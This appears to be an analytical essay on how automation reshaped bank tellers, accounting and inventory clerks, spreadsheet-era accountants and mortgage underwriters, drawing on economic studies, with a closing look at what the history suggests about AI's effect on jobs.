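Nobody at the bank approves an ordinary machine withdrawal, so the share of withdrawals approved by a person fell as use of the machines grew. The size of the fall is hard to estimate without a matching count of tellers' transactions. Approving a withdrawal was a small decision that mostly followed rules, much like a telephone operator's choice of route.

### Fewer tellers per branch, more branches

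Economists often use tellers as an example of automation that did not destroy jobs, usually with figures from *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015). Between 1988 and 2004, the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks competing for market share opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. Nationally, cash machines increased from 60,000 to 352,000 between 1985 and 2002, while tellers increased from 500,000 to 527,000 (econlife, 2015).

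The work also changed as machines handled more of the cash. Banks wanted tellers to get to know customers, especially small-business owners, and sell them profitable services. Banks called this "relationship banking", and Bessen argues that it made tellers' remaining skills more valuable. The new work did not give tellers much more to decide. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*, a teller may recommend a loan but refers an interested customer to somebody else.

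### How much of the growth the cash machine explains

Bessen's figures imply that the number of tellers in urban branches fell by about 7 per cent. The average branch went from 20 tellers to 13 while the number of branches rose by 43 per cent, and 13/20 × 1.43 is about 0.93. Branches would have had to increase by 54 per cent to make up for the smaller staffs, and rounding in the published figures is too small to account for the difference. The national increase must therefore have come from other places or other years.

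Suppose cash machines caused the whole fall in tellers per branch. Even if they also caused every new urban branch to open, their net effect on urban teller jobs was a loss of 7 per cent. If they caused only half of the new branches, the loss was about 21 per cent. Other changes, such as the small supermarket branches that banks opened in the 1990s, probably caused some of the fall in tellers per branch. In that case the machines removed fewer jobs, but they also did less to make branches cheaper.

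The timing also fits poorly. The number of tellers grew from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010, according to *The Automated Teller Machine (ATM)* (Lewis, 2026). If we combine these figures with econlife's totals, about two-thirds of that growth had happened by 1985. From 1985 to 2002, the number of machines grew almost sixfold, while the number of tellers grew by 5 per cent.

Deregulation gave banks a separate reason to open branches. Conversable Economist notes that many states relaxed their limits on branching in the 1980s and 1990s. Stackhouse (2018), in *Why Are Banks Shuttering Branches?*, attributes a steady increase in branches to a federal law that let banks open them across state lines. Hannan and Hanweck (2008), in *Recent Trends in the Number and Size of Bank Branches*, found that much of the rise in bank branches came from banks replacing thrifts, the savings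 institutions that had competed with them. Thrifts lost more offices between 1988 and 1996 than banks gained. If the 43 per cent increase counts only banks, it includes some branches that replaced thrift offices rather than adding workplaces.

The machines also may not have made banking cheaper. A machine transaction cost a bank about 27 cents and a teller transaction $1.07, according to Oks. Yet *Delivering Deposit Services* (1994), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, found that banks had not made the savings they expected from replacing offices with machines, although their profits had risen slightly. One possible reason is that people use a convenient machine more often, and four visits to the machine cost the bank about as much as one visit to a teller. The study predates the rapid installation of machines in the later 1990s, so it weakens the claim about cheaper branches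 but doesn't refute it for the whole period.

Meanwhile, banks as a whole were cutting staff. Craig reports that employment in American banking peaked at about 1.5 million in 1989 and was more than 6 per cent lower by 1996. Bank assets grew by 15 per cent after inflation between 1988 and 1995, so weak demand was not the cause. Mergers were not the main cause either, since an acquisition reduced employment by only 1 or 2 per cent after accounting for other differences between banks. The remaining explanation was that machines and software had replaced labour. Craig's companion study, *The long-run demand for labor in the banking industry* (1997), found that technology explained the decline only at large banks. Morisi (1996), in *Commercial banking transformed by computer technology*, is more cautious about the role of technology, giving bank failures and mergers as causes and cash machines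 as a possible one.

These figures cover all bank employees, including bookkeepers and the clerks who processed cheques, so teller employment could have held steady while the total fell. Comparing only 1985 with 2002 could also miss a dip in between. The evidence suggests that new branches offset much of the direct loss of teller jobs to cash machines. The most likely explanations for most of the growth in teller jobs are instead deregulation and rising demand for banking.

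### The fall after 2010

The counts below come from different sources, so small differences between them mean little.

| Year | Tellers in the United States | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | just under 300,000 | Lewis |
| 1985 | 500,000 | econlife |
| 2002 | 527,000 | econlife |
| 2010 | about 600,000 | Lewis |
| 2025 | 339,200 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2035 (projected) | 294,500 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

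On these figures, teller employment fell by about 43 per cent between 2010 and 2025. Kiernan, in *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, puts the fall since 2010 at nearly 30 per cent, which implies that there were about 486,000 tellers in 2010. That starting number looks too low, because Bankrate quotes an official count of 502,700 from later in the decade, when employment was already falling. Oks counts only full-time tellers and finds 332,000 in 2010, 235,000 in 2016 and 164,000 in 2022. Comparing the full-time figure for 2010 with the official total for 2025 would hide the decline.

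The number of bank branches peaked in 2009. Future of Capitalism (2016) quotes Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures showing that banks closed 4,821 branches between 2009 and 2014, cutting the total by about 5 per cent. The decline then sped up. *Bank teller hiring in 2026*, an article from the recruitment software company eSkill, cites a Federal Reserve study that found a further 19 per cent decline by 2024.

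Together these declines leave about 23 per cent fewer branches, which explains only around half of the fall in tellers. The average surviving branch must also employ roughly a quarter fewer tellers. Some teller jobs have become "universal banker" jobs, which combine counter work with talking to customers about loans and investments. The drop in tellers therefore overstates the loss of branch jobs, though it is unclear by how much.

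Kiernan finds that pay for the new jobs of universal and relationship banker fell from nearly $70,000 when the roles appeared in the early 2010s to about $52,000 more recently. Only 4 per cent of tellers move up to better-paid jobs such as loan officer. Selling and advice outlasted cash handling, as Bessen expected, but often in jobs other than teller and at falling pay.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects machines to reduce staffing further. Video kiosks let one teller serve customers at several branches, though a person still handles each case. Newer cash machines can issue debit cards and also take over the judgement of whether a note is counterfeit.

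### How tellers lost their customers

Cash machines took over some of the work done at bank branches, but customers still came in to deposit cheques, ask questions and sort out problems, and tellers could then offer them a credit card or a loan. A banking app lets customers check a balance, send money and deposit a cheque by photographing it, without visiting a branch. Oks argues that this is why mobile banking reduced teller jobs when cash machines had not. Tellers' sales work depended on customers coming in for routine tasks, so being good at selling was little help once those customers stopped coming.

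Growth in demand could not save tellers' jobs either, because a branch doesn't need more tellers when customers make twice as many transfers on their phones. Telephone callers also took over part of an operator's work when they began to dial, but they still used the company's exchange, whereas bank customers stopped using the branches where tellers worked.

Changes in the law helped customers bank without visiting a branch. Congress gave electronic signatures the same legal standing as handwritten ones in 2000 (Schickling, 2026, in *Vanguard Chief Economist*), and the Check 21 Act of 2003 helped to make phone deposits possible, according to Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker*. The share of bank customers who called branches their main way of banking fell from 36 per cent in 2007 to 9 per cent by 2025.

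Oks argues mostly from timing that the iPhone caused the decline. Teller employment was about the same in 2010 as in 2007, so the financial crisis is an unlikely cause, and cash machines had already spread as far as they were going to. Branch closures were also concentrated in wealthier areas, where people took up digital banking sooner. But the New York Fed's economists listed slow growth and stricter regulation as other possible reasons for closures, and teller employment collapsed again during the COVID-19 pandemic. Customers had also been able to bank on a computer since the 1990s.

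Feigenbaum and Gross compared similar towns with and without dial telephones, but Oks makes no such comparison for mobile banking, so the size of the mobile phone's effect remains uncertain. Oks cites Bank of America, which went from 288,000 employees in 2010 to 204,000 in 2018, but those totals include every kind of job. The evidence is better for an effect from digital banking in general than from the mobile phone alone.

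### Whether AI is still in its cash-machine phase

Politicians and commentators still use tellers to reassure people about AI. When an interviewer asked US Vice President J. D. Vance about AI making workers obsolete, he replied that there are more bank tellers today than when the cash machine was created. Oks calls this wrong. It is narrowly true on the table's figures, since 339,200 is more than the 1970 count, but Vance left out the loss of about 260,000 jobs since 2010. Creators' *What Bank ATMs Teach Us About AI*, a newspaper column from August 2026, also draws on the years when branches multiplied.

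Economists who know the whole history disagree about where AI fits in it. Schickling, the chief economist of the investment company Vanguard, wrote in August 2026 that AI is still closer to the cash machine than to mobile banking, citing the lack of widespread job losses in the occupations most exposed to AI. In Schickling's view, larger disruption would require companies to reorganise their work around the technology.

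Oks mostly agrees about the present. Companies are fitting AI into jobs designed for people, and Oks expects modest productivity gains and little displacement while that continues. But Oks finds this less reassuring. Oks expects companies eventually to build new ways of working around AI, up to fully automated firms, and sees no clear reason why these would need to involve people.

The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey thinks we should ask whether the customer can do without a job, rather than whether a machine can do it, according to AI Directory's summary of his Financial Times column. The washing machine let households wash their own clothes, rather than doing a laundress's work for her employer. Similarly, a homeowner might now ask a chatbot why the boiler is losing pressure instead of calling an engineer. Even a poor substitute can take work from a professional. Frey (2026), in *This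 Is Why You’re Drowning in Busywork*, describes asking ChatGPT about a rat in the garden instead of calling an exterminator, and setting the trap it suggested, which the rat ignored.

Employment figures are a poor way to settle this argument. In 2010, three years after the iPhone went on sale, anyone relying on them would have had reason to think tellers' jobs were safe. Schickling's evidence about AI also consists of employment figures, so it describes the present better than it predicts the future. Hiring may show a decline sooner, since Kiernan finds that job postings for tellers have fallen by almost two-thirds since 2010, much more than employment. The most direct evidence on Frey's question would be whether customers still bring their problems to the people who used to solve them.

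## Accounting clerks and inventory clerks: the same software, opposite results

In 1980 accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, while inventory clerks checked stock against specifications, listed it and worked out prices. Both jobs consisted largely of routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, and computers took over many of them. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) found that the two occupations then moved in opposite directions.

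| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Employed in 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Employed in 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Change in employment | −32% | +175% |
| Average hourly wage, 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Average hourly wage, 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |
| Change in wage after inflation | +39% | −13% |

In 1980 inventory clerks earned about 9 per cent more than accounting clerks, a group that includes bookkeepers. By 2018 inventory clerks earned about a third less. Anyone forecasting from the number of tasks a computer could do would have expected similar results for both groups.

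### Why it matters which tasks the machine takes

Autor and Thompson's explanation assumes that each worker in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that remain after automation. It also assumes that a person who can do a hard task can do the easier ones, but not the other way round.

If software takes over an occupation's hardest tasks, people who could do only the easier ones now qualify, more of them take the job, and competition lowers the wage. According to Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement*, this happened to inventory clerks. Handheld scanners and inventory systems took over tracking and pricing, which had required training, and left mainly physical work such as counting and stocking. Thompson gives taxi drivers as another example in MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*. Satellite navigation made knowledge of the streets less valuable,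 so more people could drive a taxi and drivers earned less.

Accounting software instead took over the clerks' simplest tasks, filing and basic arithmetic, so they spent more of their day on complicated reconciliations and other problems. Fewer people can do that work, and those who can are more productive and better paid.

In the formal model, tasks and workers have expertise levels between 0 and 1, and machines can do every task up to a level I, which rises over time. If an occupation's hardest task is at 0.6, only workers at 0.6 or above can enter while I is below 0.6. Their wage rises with I because machines make them more productive. When I reaches 0.6, only generic tasks that need no training remain. Anyone can now do the job, so employment jumps and the wage drops to that of every other job that requires no expertise. Further automation then slowly draws workers away again.

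This model fits inventory clerks better than accounting clerks. It assumes that an occupation's hardest task determines who can enter, so automating the easy tasks does not change who can enter. Employment in an occupation like accounting therefore stays constant in the model, falling only relative to occupations that have become easier to enter, but in reality the number of accounting clerks fell by half a million.

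One possible reason is that employers never bundled the tasks as tightly as the model assumes. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, entry-level clerks post transactions and add up accounts, while more advanced clerks check that the data are complete and accurate. If software takes over the posting, an employer can stop hiring clerks who would do little else.

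### Measuring expertise from the words in a job description

Autor and Thompson wanted to test the idea on all kinds of work without relying on anyone's opinion of a job, so they measured expertise by the rarity of the words used to describe each job. Specialists coin words for things that outsiders seldom discuss, so an expert word, such as "elasticity", is rare and appears mostly in one field. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it indicates less expertise because it appears in writing on many subjects.

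The scores come from a frequency guide to 140,000 words in school and college reading. A correction based on words familiar to nine- and ten-year-olds keeps everyday words such as "mop" from counting as expert vocabulary. Each task's score is the average of its word scores, and each occupation's score is the average of its task scores.

Autor and Thompson then compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They used a language model to convert each description into numbers representing its meaning, so they could match tasks even when the wording had changed. They counted unmatched tasks from 1977 as removed and unmatched tasks from 2018 as added. For file clerks, for example, operating a keypunch was removed and entering data into a computer system was added. The comparison covers 303 occupations, which make up nearly all civilian employment in the United States.

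Occupations that scored one standard deviation higher in expertise paid about 16 per cent more in 1980 and 31 per cent more in 2018, both measured on a logarithmic scale. Among occupations with similar levels of education, the differences were about 14 and 17 per cent. The scores capture specialised knowledge better than authority to decide, and they work badly for managers because managers' job descriptions use common phrases such as "prepare plans".

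Changes in expertise had the predicted effects. When an occupation's expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation over a decade, its wages typically grew about 2 per cent more than those of comparable occupations, and its employment about 5 per cent less. The number of tasks had a separate effect. A 10 per cent increase was associated with about 3 per cent higher wages and 14 per cent higher employment.

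These relationships are statistically clear but explain little of what happened to any one occupation. On its own, the change in expertise accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in wage growth and 2 per cent of the variation in employment growth. At the estimated rate, inventory clerks' expertise would have had to fall by about half a standard deviation every decade to explain the whole increase in their number. Allowing for the general growth of American employment reduces that to about 0.3 standard deviations, which is still very large for this sample.

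About two-thirds of the removed tasks were routine, compared with 17 per cent of the added ones. To try to separate the effect of automation from other causes of task change, Autor and Thompson also calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all its routine tasks in 1977. Wages later rose in occupations where they predicted a gain in expertise and fell where they predicted a loss.

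The result for employment is weaker. In the full sample, the predicted change in expertise was almost unrelated to employment (coefficient −0.016, standard error 0.040). A clear negative relationship (−0.164, standard error 0.041) appeared only after Autor and Thompson dropped four occupations that had shrunk dramatically, including telephone operators. They also left out bank tellers, because all their tasks counted as routine and the calculation works only if some tasks remain. The framework is therefore most useful for jobs that machines can only partly do.

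### Other explanations for the contrast

Warehousing grew enormously over the same years. Autor and Thompson note that Amazon, which pioneered modern inventory systems, became the second-largest private employer in the United States. More goods to store and ship would have increased the number of inventory clerks even if their tasks had not changed.

But rising demand alone should also have raised inventory clerks' pay, which fell. Easier entry explains both the growth in jobs and the fall in pay, and it probably worked together with rising demand. Some of the fall in pay may be unrelated to inventory software, since real wages for men with only a high-school education fell by about 2 per cent per decade across the economy. Autor and Thompson also could not determine how much of the fall in average pay in such occupations came from existing workers earning less and how much from less skilled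 people joining.

The main rival explanation for accounting clerks is that demand for their work had little room to grow. A firm needs its books balanced only once, however cheap that becomes. By Bessen's rule, employment then falls as productivity rises, even if qualified people are not scarce. Autor and Thompson exclude this case from their model by assuming an elasticity above 1, but they accept it as a plausible alternative. Average pay would also have risen if the least skilled clerks left first.

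Job advertisements suggest that office work became more demanding. NBER's *Computerization's Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries* describes firms whose advertisements for office support staff did not mention technology in 2007 and 2010 but did later. These firms substantially raised their education requirements in the year they adopted new technology and in the following two years. Forsythe, a researcher quoted by the University of Illinois, says one or two people now do the work of an office full of secretaries while also using Excel and accounting software. This evidence fits both explanations, because a firm that needs fewer clerks can also be choosier.

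Some of the growth in inventory clerks could also come from changes in job titles. In *Predicting AI job exposure*, Evans imagines a stock clerk who becomes a "posting machine operator" when the machines arrive and a stock clerk again when software replaces the machines, while serving the same purpose throughout. Such relabelling is unlikely to account for most of an increase of more than 900,000.

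### More clerks with less to decide

An inventory clerk's old tasks included judging whether goods met their specifications and flagging items priced below the government support price. Once a system makes these comparisons, the clerk supplies the information and moves the goods. The number of clerks nearly tripled, while each one seems to have had less to decide. In 2013 an undercover worker at Amazon, quoted by Autor and Thompson, said of the job that "we don't think for ourselves", but this is one person's account. Nobody has measured what share of inventory decisions people make, so the decline is inferred from the tasks that disappeared.

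The remaining accounting clerks kept the harder cases, such as accounts that would not reconcile. Yet people probably do a smaller share of the work in bookkeeping too, since software now handles many routine entries that clerks once made. The two occupations differ in how much judgement the remaining clerks exercise. Even accounting clerks' judgement has limits. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, auditing clerks may correct small errors themselves but typically report major discrepancies to senior staff.

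Inventory work may change direction again. Amazon plans to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots over the coming decades. If robots take over the lifting and stocking, Autor and Thompson expect the remaining jobs to become scarcer, more technical and better paid. Warehouses could then employ far fewer people, with each exercising more judgement.

### The spreadsheet and the demand for analysis

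Bookkeeping software reduced the need for clerks, but spreadsheet software created work for accountants. Before 1979 a spreadsheet was a large sheet of paper ruled into rows and columns, and the totals from several sheets might feed into a master sheet. Changing one number could mean hours of work with a pencil, an eraser and a desk calculator, according to a passage Naughton quotes in *So is the spreadsheet an example of job-destroying automation*. Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston's VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, went on sale on 17 October 1979 (AB magazine, *Fintech’s footprint*). A cell could hold a formula that referred to other cells, so changing one number updated every result that depended on it.

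VisiCalc's first registered owner was an accountant named Sneider. In a radio programme transcribed by WFAE (2015), he recalls that clients began to play "the what-if game", asking what would happen if they hired more people, charged a little less or borrowed more money. When each answer took an accountant a day, a shop owner would pay for one only if it was worth more than a day's fee. Once the answer took seconds, many smaller questions became worth asking. Evans makes a similar point about estimating what an investment's future earnings are worth today. If that takes 30 seconds instead of a week, people will do it more often and start doing different kinds of analysis.

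NPR's Planet Money estimated that in the 35 years after VisiCalc's launch, the United States lost about 400,000 jobs for bookkeepers and accounting clerks and gained about 600,000 for other accountants. BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything* repeats these figures. The latest official counts come from the clerks' page already mentioned and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Accountants and Auditors* and *Financial Analysts* pages.

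| Occupation | Change after 1979 (Planet Money) | Latest official count | Official projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | about −400,000 | 1,532,400 (2025) | −6% by 2035 |
| Accountants and auditors | about +600,000 | 1,579,800 (2024) | +5% by 2034 |
| Financial analysts | – | 443,100 (2025) | +7% by 2035 |

The official count of clerks is well above Autor and Thompson's 1.11 million for 2018, but the two sources count the occupation differently, so the gap is not evidence of a recovery. Financial analysts are hard to trace back to 1980 because, as Evans points out, many finance job categories appear in and disappear from the census. MediaPost's *Programmatic Automation Will Create Jobs* reports that the accounting and bookkeeping industry grew from 299,000 jobs in 1979 to 520,400 in 1989, a rise of 74 per cent, but this leaves out accountants employed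 in other industries.

The spreadsheet did not cause all of this growth. Evans notes that the number of accountants kept rising through a century of calculating machines, punch cards and mainframes, and that new regulations caused a surge in hiring. Faster recalculation probably contributed, given the timing and Sneider's account, but these counts don't measure how much.

Spreadsheets automated the analysis stage of a decision and left the choice to people. A shop owner who used one to compare ten prices still picked the price, so the human share of such decisions did not fall. But the calculations influenced the choice. Kestenbaum (2017) reports that the spreadsheet changed how people assigned value and made decisions, and quotes a 1984 description of its world view as "reality by the numbers". Much of the new work also consisted of giving advice. Financial analysts recommend investments,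 but somebody else often decides whether to buy.

AI is taking over more of the analysis. Murray (2025) describes research by Choi and Xie in which accountants who used generative AI supported more clients and closed the books faster. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *AI and the accounting profession* reports that companies are hiring fewer people for traditional accounting work and more to automate it, although AI roles made up less than 3 per cent of job postings in each accounting area.

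## Mortgage underwriting: a lending decision moved into software

In the 1990s American mortgage lenders let software approve loans, whereas a spreadsheet leaves the decision to its user. One early beneficiary was Louise Beyler of Gainesville, Georgia, who was self-employed, earned $19,000 a year and wanted to buy a $105,500 home. The payments would take nearly 45 per cent of her income. Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015*, quote her case from a 1996 article promoting the new systems.

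A few years earlier, Beyler's application would have gone to an underwriter, the employee who judges whether a borrower is likely to repay. Underwriters began with "knockout" rules, which set a separate limit for each risk. Mortgage payments could normally take up to 28 per cent of income, and all debt payments up to 36 per cent. The first limit allowed about $440 a month on her income, but she needed about $710. An underwriter could still make an exception if she had, say, a large down payment or an excellent credit record. Underwriters learned from older colleagues how to weigh these factors against each other.

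Underwriters applied limits that others had set. Most lenders followed guidelines from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages so that lenders have money for new ones. Underwriters were involved in every loan but used their own judgement mainly on applications near or beyond the limits.

### From copying underwriters to predicting default

When interest rates fell in 1992 and 1993, homeowners rushed to replace their mortgages with cheaper ones, and approved loans took two months on average to close. Lenders could not find enough qualified underwriters in such booms. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, had already begun building software so that each employee could handle more loans. The developers studied how expert underwriters decided and wrote rules to reproduce their decisions. Talebzadeh, Mandutianu and Winner (1995), in *Countrywide Loan-Underwriting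 Expert System*, report that the system, CLUES, went into service in February 1993 and was soon processing more than 8,500 loans a month.

Software that copied expert underwriters also copied their mistakes. Few borrowers default, so an underwriter sees too few bad loans to learn how much extra debt a large down payment can offset. By 1995, people in the industry were questioning the accuracy of this software.

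Fannie Mae released Desktop Underwriter in 1995. Its early versions mostly automated the company's existing guidelines, according to *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025). Lenders tested Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector in 1994, and it went on general release the next year. Unlike the early Desktop Underwriter, it used new rules. Freddie Mac's analysts had compared large numbers of past loans to find which features predicted default. Down payments and credit scores predicted it well, but the ratio of debt payments to income added little. Foote and colleagues explain that borrowers usually default after a shock such as losing a job, and a low ratio at the start gives little protection against losing a whole income.

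Loan Prospector's formula was secret, but Freddie Mac published a one-page worksheet for a related loan programme. A loan qualified if its "risk units" on the worksheet totalled 15 or fewer. Foote and colleagues apply the worksheet to hypothetical borrowers, two of whom appear below.

| | Borrower A | Borrower B |
|---|---|---|
| Down payment | 10% (0 units) | 10% (0 units) |
| Credit score | over 790 (−16) | 640 (+17) |
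| Debt payments as a share of income | over 50.5% (+30) | below 32.6% (0) |
| Total | 14: qualifies | 17: does not qualify |

Applicant A would have failed the old 36 per cent limit, and B would have met it. The worksheet reverses these results because A's credit record outweighs the heavy debt. Beyler's lender used an automated system and approved her loan in three days.

### Which applications still reached a person

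For most loans, Loan Prospector returned one of two results. "Accept" meant that Freddie Mac would buy the loan without further analysis. "Caution" meant that an underwriter had to review the application by hand, and could still find the loan eligible. CLUES worked the same way, and Countrywide funded the loans that CLUES approved without further review. The software could therefore approve a loan on its own, but only a person could formally refuse one.

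Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that lenders who adopted Loan Prospector refused applicants about 11 days sooner than similar lenders did. Underwriters may often have treated a "caution" from the software as a reason to refuse without much further work, or they may have reached the difficult files earlier. The timing data cannot distinguish these explanations.

The share of applications that needed a person fell as Freddie Mac revised its formula. Gates, Waldron and Zorn (2003), in *Automated Underwriting*, ran the same set of 2002 applications through successive versions of the formula. The 1995 version accepted 52 per cent of applications from low- and moderate-income households. The 2002 version accepted 83 per cent of them, and 90 per cent of those from other households.

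About two-thirds of American home mortgages went through an automated system in 2002, according to *Automated Underwriting*, a retrospective on the credit law blog Credit Slips. If all the systems accepted the same share of applications as Loan Prospector, software alone made the credit judgement for roughly 55 to 60 per cent of mortgages, and people made it for the rest. This estimate covers only the judgement of risk. Lenders' staff still had to check documents and property values for the loans the software accepted, and could presumably stop one if they found a problem.

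Human underwriters still handled most borrowers with little or no conventional credit history and many of the riskiest ones. Feldman (1996), in *AU, Borrowing Costs and the Profitability of Mortgage Origination*, warned that borderline applicants might have to bear all the fixed costs of human underwriting, which lenders had previously spread across all applicants. Passmore and Sparks, in *The Effect of Automated Underwriting on the Profitability of Mortgage Securitization*, expected automation to lower the cost of processing low-risk applications but to have little effect on the cost of processing high-risk ones.

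### Freddie Mac's contest with its underwriters

Freddie Mac had an unusual chance to compare underwriters with its scoring worksheet after it bought about 1,000 loans from one lender under a programme for lower-income borrowers. Its quality inspectors suspected that many of the loans fell outside the guidelines. Staff scored 700 of them with the worksheet in a few hours, while underwriters took six months to review all 1,000. Each method approved about half the loans, but often not the same ones.

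Over the next three years, loans the worksheet had marked as substandard went into foreclosure almost three times as often as those it had passed. Loans the underwriters had marked as substandard performed almost exactly like those they had approved, and a Freddie Mac analyst compared the underwriters' ratings to flipping coins.

Researchers later put the loans through two versions of Loan Prospector. In the table below, 1.00 is the average rate at which borrowers in the whole group fell 90 days behind on their payments.

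| Software | Underwriter | Share of loans, 1995 version | Relative delinquency, 1995 version | Share of loans, 2000 version | Relative delinquency, 2000 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 24% | 0.21 | 45% | 0.66 |
| Accept | Caution | 21% | 0.21 | 43% | 0.75 |
| Caution | Caution | 28% | 1.52 | 6% | 2.55 |
| Caution | Accept | 28% | 1.75 | 7% | 3.52 |

When the software and the underwriters disagreed, the software was right far more often. Among loans the 1995 version accepted, the delinquency rate was the same whatever the underwriter's opinion. The 2000 version accepted many more loans than the underwriters had, and its loans still performed better than theirs.

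The 1995 version is the fairer test, because by 2000 Freddie Mac had seen several years of payments on loans like these. The sample also put the underwriters at a disadvantage, because the original lender's staff had already approved every loan and had probably screened out the most obvious bad risks. All the loans came from one lender and one programme, and Gates and colleagues worked for the company that sold the software. Still, these limits can hardly explain a gap this wide. The underwriters worked without the software's ratings, so the comparison did not test whether a person can improve on a machine's recommendation.

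A randomised experiment in car lending had a similar result. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, found that loans underwritten by a machine earned more and defaulted less than loans underwritten by people. Random assignment avoids the problem of a pre-selected sample, though car loans are smaller and shorter than mortgages.

### Larger loans, and house prices that moved together

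The two companies' systems arrived at about the same time but used different rules, so researchers can separate the effect of automating a decision from the effect of changing the rules behind it. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared the first lenders to use Loan Prospector with the first to use Desktop Underwriter. Lenders mostly chose the system of the company that already bought their loans, so the choice had little to do with their customers or plans. The comparison starts in 1992 and ends in 1996 because Fannie Mae adopted similar statistical rules around 1997.

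Before the change, 22 per cent of these lenders' home-purchase loans exceeded two and a half times the borrower's income. At the lenders using Loan Prospector, that share rose by about 2 percentage points more than at the others, an increase of roughly 10 per cent. The estimate compares borrowers with similar incomes in the same ZIP code in the same year. It is close to zero for loans that had to meet other underwriting rules anyway, such as federally insured ones, which makes it more likely that the new rules caused the increase. The size of the increase is less certain, because an earlier draft by Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, from March 2024, put it at around 30 per cent.

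House prices also rose faster where the Loan Prospector lenders did more business. Where these lenders' market share was 4.4 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, prices were about 1.8 per cent higher by 1996. Prices in these places had not been growing faster beforehand. Lenders' adoption of Desktop Underwriter had no clear effect on prices, so automation by itself does not seem to have raised them.

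Automated underwriting didn't save much time on home purchases either. Fannie Mae aimed to cut processing from eight weeks to five days (McDonald, Pepe and colleagues, 1997, *Desktop Underwriter*). Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that early adopters of either system closed home-purchase loans only three to four days sooner than similar lenders. Buyers and sellers often pick a closing date that suits their move, which limits how much faster a purchase can go. Foote and colleagues found a much larger drop in processing times for refinancing, which doesn't involve a move.

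Shared software also linked distant housing markets. When many lenders use one system, a change to its rules reaches all their customers at once, whereas underwriters applying the old guidelines used their discretion differently. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that house prices in two counties moved more closely together if both had many early Loan Prospector lenders, even when these were different companies. A one-standard-deviation increase in this shared exposure raised the correlation between the counties' price growth by about 1 percentage point. This effect was small, but it appeared only after the lenders adopted the software. The link for Desktop Underwriter appeared later, after Fannie Mae had changed its rules.

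Researchers disagree about whether the new rules helped cause the housing boom of the 2000s. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan extend their local results to the whole country and calculate that the two systems could account for a 16 per cent rise in house prices between 1993 and 2005. They acknowledge that this requires strong assumptions, including that later adopters had the same effect as early ones.

Foote and colleagues agree that technology loosened lending standards in the 1990s but reject it as the cause of the boom. They argue that looser income limits should mainly help people whose current income is low, especially young graduates who expect to earn more later. Loan sizes did rise relative to income among lower earners in the 1990s. During the boom, however, they grew by similar proportions at all income levels, as one would expect if everyone thought house prices would keep rising.

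Johnson and Tzur-Ilan reply that the new rules increased borrowing at all income levels, so growth at every level does not rule out the rules as a cause. They also point out that lenders adopted the software gradually, so its effect on prices need not have appeared at once. Their local comparison is good evidence that the rules raised some prices by 1996, but much weaker evidence about 2005, because by then expectations had had years to build on the first increases. The two explanations are also compatible. In a 2018 version of their paper, Foote and colleagues allowed that the technology may have helped the boom grow by making it easier for borrowers and lenders to act on their optimism.

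### Lending volume and underwriters' jobs

The US Standard Occupational Classification counts loan underwriters as loan officers, a group that also includes the people who find customers and take applications. Official employment figures for loan officers cannot show how many underwriters the software replaced, because gains in sales jobs could hide losses in underwriting.

The accept rates give a rough estimate of how much lending would have had to grow to keep the same number of underwriters employed. If accepted applications took no underwriter time and the rest took as long as before, a lender that ran every application through the 2002 version of Loan Prospector would need underwriters for only 10 to 17 per cent of them. It would have to handle six to ten times as many applications to keep all its underwriters. If a third of the country's applications stayed outside the automated systems,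 national volume would have to rise to between 2.2 and 2.5 times its old level. These figures overstate the loss of work, because the remaining applications are harder than average and accepted loans still need some checking.

Lower costs were unlikely to produce that much growth in home purchases. Fannie Mae estimated that automated underwriting saved up to $1,500 a loan, about 1.4 per cent of the price of Beyler's home. That saving might persuade more owners to refinance, but changes in interest rates affect refinancing much more. The looser rules probably added more borrowers than the lower costs did.

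Timing makes it hard to separate the effects of software and lending volume in the 1990s. Many lenders were slow to adopt the systems because they were expensive. A Loan Prospector approval cost about $400 in 1995, and one lender complained that it saved no money overall. In early 1997, fewer than a quarter of eligible loans went through either company's system. Use then jumped in 1998, when a refinancing boom again threatened to leave lenders short of underwriters. Software was reducing the work per loan just as the number of loans soared, so lenders could avoid hiring more underwriters and did not have to dismiss any.

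The effects of software and loan volume on lending jobs are easier to separate after 2001. Use of the two systems levelled off at just over 60 per cent and was still around two-thirds in 2023, while purchase lending kept growing until 2005 and fell sharply after 2007. Lower volume is therefore a better explanation than new software for the lending jobs lost in the housing crash. But software also weakens the link between volume and hiring. Fuster and colleagues (2019) found in *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* that lenders with fully online applications coped better with surges in demand than traditional lenders.

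Feldman reported in 1996 that some industry experts expected underwriters to earn less, because the software would let estate agents and financial planners do the same work. Autor and Thompson's argument about expertise suggests that the remaining underwriters would earn more, since the software handled the easy applications and they handled the hard ones. Both could be true if fewer specialists handled difficult loans while less skilled staff entered data for the rest.

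### Who decides now

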